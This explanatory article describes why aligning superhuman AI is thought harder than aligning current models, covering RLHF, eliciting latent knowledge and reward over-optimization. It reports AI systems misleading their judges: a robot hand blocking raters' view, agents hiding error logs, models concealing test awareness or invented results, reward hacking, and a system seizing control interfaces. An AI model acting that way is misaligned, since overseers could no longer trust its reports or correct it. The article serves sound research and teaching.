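# Aligning AI far more capable than humans: why it is thought harder than aligning current models, and the objection that present techniques are immature

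## The argument, the objection and the terms

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. The term refers to the system's aims, not its ability or morality. An aligned system can be too weak to do what its user wants, and it can also help a user do harm. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on automating safety research, gives the example of a system that runs a phishing campaign exactly as a ruthless scammer wants.

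Developers align today's AI systems largely by training them on human judgements of their outputs. Many researchers argue that this approach must fail for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human in nearly every domain, because people could not understand its work well enough to judge it. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, named the problem of aligning such a system "superalignment". Critics answer that alignment techniques do not yet work reliably on existing models, and that it is unrealistic to skip the difficulties between aligning those models and aligning a superintelligence. Both positions depend on details of how the training works.

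### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first train a large language model to predict what comes next in a vast body of writing, which leaves it poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model trained only to predict text names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and facts about the year 2009. A model with further training gives only the name and Bush's dates in office.

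Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods behind that change, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the recipe that Lambert treats as canonical in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They worked at OpenAI, where they applied the recipe to the company's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

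OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked the model's answers, usually between four and nine of them. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair records which of two answers a person preferred.

People are too slow and too expensive to rate every answer a model gives during training, so Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the contractors' choices. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The numbers translate into predicted choices by this rule:

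P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change these chances. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

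In the last stage the model answers fresh prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to look at these answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, the algorithm tries to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that it gave y before this stage began, and β is a constant that the developers choose. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model. For an answer that has become ten times as likely as before, the penalty is about 2.3β. Developers include it because a reward model assigns a score to any string of words, while only a tiny fraction of possible strings mean anything to a human. *Deep Learning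 for Physicists* (2026) explains that without the penalty, too much training can end in nonsense that still earns high reward.

The method worked well by its own standard. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers even when it had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

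A preference is also weaker than a verdict of "correct". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. The judge is the person or model whose verdict on an output serves as the training or test signal. Ground truth is the correct verdict on that output, whether or not the judge can reach it. In RLHF, ground truth affects the model only to the extent that the judge's choices match it.

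### AI feedback and automatically checked rewards

Companies no longer train leading models with RLHF alone. Lambert lists it as one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Even the preference judgments now often come from another model. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from an AI costs less than a cent, and reports that AI feedback became the default.

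An early large-scale version was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. People write a list of principles, a model reads two answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and training then proceeds as in RLHF. A newer variant uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, about a museum exhibit, the answer must name exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and should use language that stimulates curiosity. Checking the number of artefacts is a crisp task, meaning it has clear criteria of success, while judging whether the language stimulates curiosity is a fuzzy task, meaning competent experts may disagree.

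Automatically checked rewards don't need a judge of this kind. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and rewards the model if the answer matches or the code passes. This method drove much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort these and other sources of reward by how much human involvement they still require. Their survey shows that human judgement more often moves to another part of the process than disappears.

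| Source of the reward | What settles the score of an output | Where human judgement enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human comparison | A rater's choice | In every verdict |
| Reward model | A model fitted to earlier human choices | In the choices it learned from |
| AI judge | A language model applying principles or a rubric | In the criteria, and in the preferences behind the judge's own training |
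| Checked reward | A known answer, a test suite or a formal rule | In the choice of task and in the answer, tests or rule |
| Agreement or confidence | How consistent or certain the model's own answers are | In the goals, and usually in the tasks |

Each source has a different weakness. Rewarding a model when its answers agree can reinforce a mistake they all share. Gaps in a test suite encourage reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal or test without doing the intended task. Fuzzy tasks, which include much of what people want from an assistant, have no complete checker, so their rewards depend on human preferences or on a model that imitates them. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact mix. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that some research got the best results by sending the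 hard cases to humans and the rest to AI.

### The argument in five steps

The case for expecting failure runs as follows.

1. Training rewards what the judge approves.
2. Approval departs from ground truth once outputs exceed the judge's understanding.
3. Training finds that difference and widens it.
4. Without ground truth, the developers cannot see the failure and correct it.
5. If the system is powerful enough, an uncorrected failure may be irreversible.

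Step 1 restates the procedure. The reward model learns from human approval, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true or good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) bases much of its criticism on this point.

Step 2 introduces the capability gap, meaning how far the supervised system exceeds its judge on a given task. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now leads a team at Anthropic, graphs it in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. On his graph, the difficulty of what AI can do rises with progress, while the difficulty of what humans can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expects RLHF to start failing where the two lines cross. That point is some way above what humans can do themselves, because checking is usually easier than doing. A spectator can see who won a chess game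 without being able to play like the winner, and a programmer can confirm a bug that somebody points out more easily than find it. So the judge can be less able than the system but must be able to tell good work from bad, and the claim in step 2 is that this ability also has a limit.

There is evidence that people already struggle to judge AI output on some tasks. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which human evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries of passages. Raters may also approve a wrong answer that sounds confident, or mark down a correct one they cannot understand. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes the second mistake as a limit on how good a model can become, because training then teaches the model to stay within the raters' understanding.

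Training can widen the difference, as step 3 claims, rather than just pass on the judge's errors at the rate they occur, because it selects for high scores. Reinforcement learning tries many outputs and strengthens whichever score best, so an output that scores well because the judge is mistaken gets the same reinforcement as one that scores well on merit. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, with human raters watching flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move into the line of sight between the raters and the object, where it looked right, instead of towards the object. The drift penalty limits how far a model can move in such a direction, but it penalizes a correct new answer in the same way as a misleading one.

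The researchers could detect the problem with the robotic hand because anyone with a fuller view than the raters' flat image of the three-dimensional scene could see the gap between hand and object. Step 4 is about the case where no fuller view exists. Leike describes the difficulty as one of measurement. To know whether a method of supervision works, researchers want real-world tasks that humans cannot evaluate unaided but that have a known correct verdict, and tasks with all these properties are hard to find. He recommends taking a real answer, planting a subtle flaw in it, and seeing whether evaluators can find the flaw, an approach he credits to another researcher at the same workshop. This gives a ground truth for the planted flaws, but it doesn't show whether evaluators would also catch the flaws that a much more capable system produces by itself. Research on this problem is called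 scalable oversight, and it looks for methods that help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system reliably.

Step 5 depends on the system's power and on what its developers have let it control. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, describe two ways correction could come too late. A system might behave well until it is strong enough to pursue aims of its own. Or people might recognise the danger and know what safe behaviour would look like, but find that the system already controls the interfaces they would use to intervene. Both are forecasts, so the word "may" in step 5 matters.

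Most of this applies to present models too. Raters already approve wrong answers and training already reinforces them, so steps 1 to 3 do not by themselves show that superintelligence is harder to align. With superintelligence, the capability gap is larger, which makes people less likely to notice and repair a mistake. When a present model writes faulty code, the program crashes or a better programmer finds the fault, and the company can train the model again. The argument that superintelligence is harder to align therefore depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. For the same reason, its supporters are only partly reassured by how well chatbots behave. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in such restricted roles is very little evidence about systems that are more independent and much more capable.

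Kim and colleagues define an ordinary system as aligned when its performance and conduct come close to a human's. For a superintelligence, human level is only the minimum, so there is no human example to match. They propose to define superalignment by the distance between what a system has the knowledge and skill to do and what it actually does. This definition doesn't depend on a human standard, but someone still has to supply a training signal that closes the distance.

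### The claim as OpenAI made it in 2023

The best-known statement of the claim is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. It announced a new team and promised that team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. They argued that current techniques such as RLHF rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and that because "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", these techniques will not scale to superintelligence.

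This covers steps 1 and 2 and the conclusion. Step 5 appears separately, in a warning about the disempowerment or even extinction of humanity, and the steps in between are implicit. Casper and colleagues supplied the most important of these that same month by arguing that models can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. Leike and Sutskever named two further assumptions that might fail in a footnote: that models carry their training over well to new situations, and that they cannot detect and undermine supervision.

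In another footnote, which matters more for the dispute that followed, the team explained that it spoke of superintelligence rather than roughly human-level AI to stress a much higher level of capability, and that it deliberately chose the harder target. Its plan for reaching that target nevertheless began with an automated alignment researcher of about human level. The team has since collapsed, and Leike has moved to Anthropic.

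### The objection in its two forms

In its first form, the objection is that present techniques are immature, so work on superintelligence skips unsolved problems. Someone can accept all five steps of the argument and still raise this objection, because it concerns what researchers should work on and what they are in a position to know. Both the argument and the objection can draw on Casper and colleagues, who divide the problems of RLHF into fundamental ones, which would require a different method, and tractable ones, which better practice could fix. The tractable problems include careless raters, unrepresentative raters, and raters who poison the data on purpose. None of these involves superhuman ability, and in 2023 the models that companies had released still leaked private information, invented facts, and broke their rules when users set out to make them do so.

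Later sources make similar complaints. According to Transformer, AI companies still struggle to build models that reliably do what they are told, and researchers have caught leading models reward hacking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) acknowledges progress in limited settings on scalable oversight, which is meant for stronger systems, but finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production. Kim and colleagues report that some critics go further and consider superalignment neither attainable nor necessary at this stage, a view they reject. These critics argue partly that nobody knows in what ways a superintelligence would surpass human experts, and that nobody can design a method for a system whose abilities and risks are unknown.

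The second form of the objection is that the argument itself makes a leap. Its five steps have a human directly judging a superintelligence. Developers would presumably first build intermediate systems, roughly at or somewhat above human level, and use them to test and improve their methods. If each system is only a little more capable than its judge, the judge's approval may stay close to ground truth at every stage, and failures may show while people can still correct them. The move from step 2 to step 4 is then in doubt, because a large capability gap between judge and system might never develop.

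Researchers who accept the 2023 claim have described routes of this kind. *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence*, a survey of the field by Kim, Yi and colleagues (2024), describes a procedure in which developers align a slightly stronger system, use it to align a stronger one still, and repeat. Leike's talk describes a similar series of levels. The first level contains tasks that humans can evaluate reliably without help. The second contains tasks that humans can evaluate with an assistant trained only on the first level. For example, they might check a large body of code with the help of a bug-finding model. Further levels follow the same pattern. Leike calls knowing when to trust such an assistant a core open problem, because above some level its work is too hard for people to check directly.

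Transformer quotes Leike as conceding that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models are not really superhuman. He does not think anyone is ready to align systems smarter than people. But he hopes the field can manage what he calls a much easier task, building a model that is as good as humans at alignment research and that humans trust more than themselves to do it well.

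## The vault thought experiment: a system that knows more than its judge

The raters who misjudged the robotic hand saw only a flat image of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which the judge also sees only a camera image, but the AI system has information about what lies behind it. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment.

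### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they leave it to the AI. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate how good the predicted footage looks. The system then searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage is rated highly.

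Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge a sequence by whether the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal at the end. If a sequence lets a thief take the diamond but leaves the camera showing a picture of it, the footage looks the same and gets the same rating, so nothing in the search favours the sequence that protects the diamond.

More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them, because a more capable system may find plans that defeat them all. The owners would then have to keep improving the sensors to keep up with their own security system.

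The AI contains the information missing from the camera feed, which makes this different from an ordinary camera failure. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that limited sense it "knows" about the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report information that it uses but does not reveal. The owners' question is simply whether the diamond is still in the room. If they got a reliable "no", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

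### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. Developers could train it on cases that people can label with confidence, such as footage from when a much weaker AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. They would hope it also answers correctly when the tampering is too clever for people to see.

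Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and answers with that. Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" compare as follows.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
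| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a fake | No | Yes | Yes |

When the diamond is safe or the theft is visible, both reporters match the label, so they get identical scores. Training changes a model only through its score, so these cases provide no basis for selecting one reporter over the other. Adding hidden thefts to the training data would make the problem worse, because people would mistakenly label them "yes" and the simulator would score better by copying the mistake.

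Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this problem and proved theorems about it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches the system's best guess. In suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks like a way to train honesty, but the method can fail outside training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally in all situations is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator.

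The second result shows only what may happen, not how likely it is. It also covers only training methods that don't favor any optimal system over another. Actual training is unlikely to be so neutral. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network little by little to improve its score, reaches some solutions more easily than others, and nobody has shown which of the two reporters it would reach. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues expect much of the difficulty to come from cases where the system's variables differ from the developers'.

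### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

ARC's researchers play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any possible situation where it would produce a bad reporter. One convincing situation is enough to reject the method, however unlikely that situation is. The researchers set this standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

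One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage, since the operator knows what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that predicts this observer's belief answers wrongly and is penalized, while the direct translator answers correctly.

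The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does. It fails only later, when the AI exploits something no human knows, such as an obscure physical effect in transistors. Christiano and colleagues then suppose that AI assistants teach the operator new science. But the predictor may have learned things that would take far more computing power to teach to people than they took to learn. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person available would still miss a theft that relied on such knowledge.

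Another proposal is to penalize the reporter for the amount of computation it does. A simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question. A translator should need less computation because it can look up what the predictor has already worked out, so the penalty should favour it.

This can fail if the predictor's picture of the world is very large. If it tracks individual atoms, finding the diamond among them might take more computation than imitating a person, whose picture of the world has stayed the same size. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as weaker than their others. They left the idea open because a translator can reuse much of the predictor's work, and because they could not rule out a set of training questions hard enough to keep the simulator needing more computation than the translator.

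At the time, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for proposals in early 2022. It received 197 and awarded $274,000, including 32 main prizes. In 2026 Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

### RLHF when the judge sees only part of what happened

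RLHF has the same problem as the imaginary vault whenever raters see less than the model does. For example, a coding agent may run hundreds of commands and show the user a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training rewards in such cases.

Let s be everything that happened in a run, and G(s) its true value by the judge's own standards. The judge sees only an observation o, forms a belief about which s produced it, and estimates the value from that belief. When the judge compares two runs, the sigmoid rule from RLHF applies to these estimates instead of the true values. A standard reward model therefore learns G_obs(s), the value the judge would expect after seeing the observation that s produces.

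A policy π is a way of behaving. Write J(π) for its average true value and J_obs(π) for its average value as the judge estimates it. RLHF pushes J_obs up. Lang and colleagues split the judge's average error into overestimation E⁺ and underestimation E⁻, both counted as positive amounts, which gives:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

They then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy.

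- Deceptive inflation: E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher. The judge overestimates the policy more, and the policy looks better overall.
- Overjustification: E⁻ is lower and J is lower. The judge underestimates the policy less, but the policy does worse in fact.

Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. Spending the whole hour on the report would leave the supervisor better informed but leave no time to plan the next steps.

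The main theorem compares a policy that looks best but isn't with the best policy, which looks worse. Relative to the best policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. Its E⁺ must therefore be larger, its E⁻ smaller, or both. A larger E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a smaller E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

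The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that the judge chooses by the sigmoid rule, that the developers have unlimited comparisons and treat them as if the judge had seen everything, and that training finds the policy that looks best. It doesn't apply when the policy that looks best really is best. So it describes the form a failure takes but not how often failures occur. "Deceptive" here refers to the judge's errors and doesn't require the system to intend anything.

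Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software while a judge reads the log. The agent can hide error messages by redirecting them, and it learns to do so in training if the judge is not suspicious enough of a missing message. In another version, a successful installation leaves no message. If the judge is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to print long output that the judge would rather not read. In small simulations with an artificial judge, the agent's behaviour switched almost exactly where the theory predicted.

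### A worked example with clean logs

An invented example shows why even a well-informed, suitably sceptical judge can fail to solve the problem. An honest agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and leaves its failures visible in the log. A concealing agent succeeds at 60% and hides every failure, so its logs are always clean. The judge scores each log by the probability that the task succeeded, so a log with a visible failure scores 0.

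A judge who trusts clean logs approves 70% of the honest agent's runs and 100% of the concealing agent's. A calibrated judge knows both success rates and knows that half the agents conceal, but can't tell which agent produced a given log. Clean logs make up 85% of all logs (the average of 70% and 100%), and successes make up 65% (the average of 70% and 60%), so the chance of success given a clean log is 0.65/0.85, or about 76%. The judge scores every clean log at this probability. The concealing agent gets that score on every run, while the honest agent gets it on 70% of runs and zero on the rest, for an average of about 0.54.

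| What the judge does or knows | Honest agent's average score | Concealing agent's average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts every clean log | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Knows that half the agents conceal | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Knows which agent produced each log | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The calibrated judge is right on average, since the mean of 0.54 and 0.76 is 0.65, the true overall success rate. But the judge still ranks the concealing agent above the honest one. Lowering the score for a clean log doesn't fix this as long as the score stays positive, because the concealing agent gets it every time and the honest agent only 70% of the time. The ranking reverses only if a clean log scores worse than a visible failure. That would make sense for a judge who minded concealment enough to count a hidden failure as more than 3.25 times as bad as a success is good.

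If the judge knows which agent produced each log, the ranking reverses. A clean log from the honest agent means certain success, while one from the concealing agent means a 60% chance of success. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that J_obs equals J if the judge knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its effects. They call this case unrealistic, but weaker information can be enough. Suppose the judge can't identify the agent but sees ten logs from the same one. An honest agent would produce ten clean logs in a row only about 3% of the time, so after seeing ten the judge can be 97% sure that the agent conceals. This works only because the judge knows how often honest agents fail, since an agent that never failed would also produce ten clean logs.

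Inspecting the machine itself avoids that problem. Each check on a concealing agent's clean log has a 40% chance of exposing a hidden failure, so five checks expose at least one 92% of the time. If the judge can't tell which logs belong to the same agent, each check corrects only one score, and the judge would have to check about 70% of clean logs to put the honest agent ahead. These checks work only if someone can establish what really happened, which in the vault would mean walking in and examining the diamond.

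Where nobody can look, developers can at least account for what the judge couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases by building the judge's beliefs into the training. In three, training found the truly best policy, which standard RLHF had missed. In the other, the judge's choices did not contain enough information to tell good behaviour from bad. Lang's follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), suggests a simpler measure for some cases, showing the reward model only what the judge saw. *RLHS* (2025) addresses a related problem, that users mispredict how an answer will work out for them, by having them judge it after a simulation of the consequences.

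### Reading a model's activations

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies to training that depends only on a system's behaviour. Much of the progress since 2025 has come from studying what happens inside the system. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that learn to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. To train these models, researchers need questions whose answers they already know.

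Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In their method, one model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English description, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the original and reconstructed activations, so no human has to approve the description. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

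The Anthropic team used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. In one test, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had the means to blackmail him. It declined and gave an ethical reason, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a constructed scenario. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions showed awareness of testing more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of them, the model almost never mentioned this awareness openly.

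Nobody can look up what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the result indirectly. The descriptions mentioned testing more often during tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) checked more directly, using questions with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for a blog author's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

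This is a small success at eliciting latent knowledge, because the activations held information that the model could not or would not state. But the experiment lacked the capability gap that worries ARC. The researchers had the right answers, and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

The verbalizer has a version of the two-reporter problem too. Its training rewards descriptions that help to reconstruct an activation, whether or not they are true. Bazzani and Mossing point out that repeating the original text could satisfy this objective. They found that some measures of usefulness fell with longer training even as reconstruction improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that both models begin by learning from summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation. The verbalizer therefore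 starts out imitating what an outside reader would say, much as a human simulator does.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that some benchmarks for tools that describe a model's activations in words can be solved from the conversation alone, and that these tools often draw on their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. In one experiment, descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet a much simpler method was better at classifying the same activations. A description can therefore identify an activation without explaining it well. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can leave such a tool unable to detect the concept it should reveal.

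These tools matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to monitor activations directly.

### Whether models report honestly by default

A common reply to the vault case is that the bad reporter may never appear. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that ordinary training on easy questions would produce the direct translator. The predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. Their counterexamples show that this could fail for some possible predictor, but it might still work for every system anyone actually builds.

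Some evidence suggests that models at least have the knowledge we want them to report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find, without labels, patterns in activations that track truth. It proposes training a model under supervision of varying quality, telling the model which quality applies, and later asking for the behaviour that suits an ideal evaluator. This too relies on the model extending the pattern correctly beyond the best supervision it has seen.

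A model may not report what it knows, as the unspoken awareness of testing suggests. Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and collected runs in which it invented a result and did not admit it. Descriptions of its activations in those passages included phrases such as "mock license records". The runs show that even a small model doesn't automatically report honestly, but they don't show how common the behaviour is, because the researchers selected them.

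Human labels contain systematic mistakes, which also counts against the reply. These mistakes put real training closer to the theorem in which training always selects the simulator than to the one in which it only might. But the first theorem applies to systems that perform optimally, and real models don't. A model could stay honest because copying the judge's mistakes would improve its training score too little for it to learn to do so.

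Christiano still takes the risk seriously. In *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 when he came back to lead the organisation, he gives a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. ARC now plans to find mechanistic explanations of why a network performs well in training, and to use them to predict when it will behave differently, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He thinks it is less likely than not that such explanations will be practical to find, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

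## Training on human approval: models that learned to mislead their raters

The vault and the installation log are theoretical cases, but researchers have also trained real models on human approval and measured what went wrong, mostly between 2017 and 2024. Their experiments show how this kind of training can fail, but the models were small and weak by present standards, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs in tests covered by TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

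### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes joint work with DeepMind on an early form of RLHF, in which a person compared pairs of short video clips. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Under the same method, a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the raters, so that it only looked as if it was grasping.

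The researchers kept the same training method and fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. This was easy because they knew what the evaluators were missing.

### How true quality rises and then falls

The hand example shows that training can exploit a judge's mistake, but not how the damage grows as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured that growth in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to rate outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a GPT-3 model to score well on one of the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

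The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations. The distance d measures how far training has moved the model. It is the square root of the average of log(π/π₀), and that average is what RLHF penalizes to limit drift. The constant a is the gain at a distance of 1, and b sets how quickly the benefit of further distance shrinks. Both constants depend on the reward model.

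Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, values invented to keep the arithmetic simple. At a distance of 12, log d is about 2.48, so the gain is 12 × (0.3 − 0.248), or about 0.62. Other distances give these results:

| Distance d | Gain in true quality R |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 7.4 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 25 | −0.55 |

The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1), which here is e², or about 7.4. At about 2.7 times that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the model is worse than before training. A developer who looked only at the reward model's score would see improvement throughout.

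Ordinary noise explains part of the shortfall. Suppose a score is true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores two points above average is then only one point better on average, because picking high scores also picks lucky errors. This kind of noise makes the gain smaller than the score suggests but doesn't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to training, which moves the model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where the reward model's rules of thumb stop working. If longer answers were always better in its data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Step 3 of the argument describes this mechanism, with the reward model here as the judge.

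Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. The drift penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the quality the model could reach at a given distance, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

In one experiment by Gao and colleagues, a wider capability gap did not lead to more exploitation of the judge. They trained models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both models, and the gap between the gold score and the reward model's score was also almost the same. But they tested only two sizes, and they thought neither model was powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They expected that their formula might not hold for models that could.

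The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to collect fresh labels and train a new reward model after each stage of training, so that the distance starts again from zero. In the example above, one run to a distance of 20 gains almost nothing, while four runs of 5 gain about 0.7 each, or 2.8 in total. This supports the objection that developers could proceed in small steps and correct their methods as they go. The calculation assumes that a and b get no worse from one round to the next and that every new set of labels is correct. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

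*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In experiments reported in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise it by only about 40%. More data of the same kind therefore delays over-optimization, but each further delay requires a much larger increase in data.

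All these experiments treat the gold model as right by definition, so they measure how far a reward model departs from it but can't detect the gold model's own errors. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation and give the robot hand as an example of what they left out.

### Raters who got worse at judging

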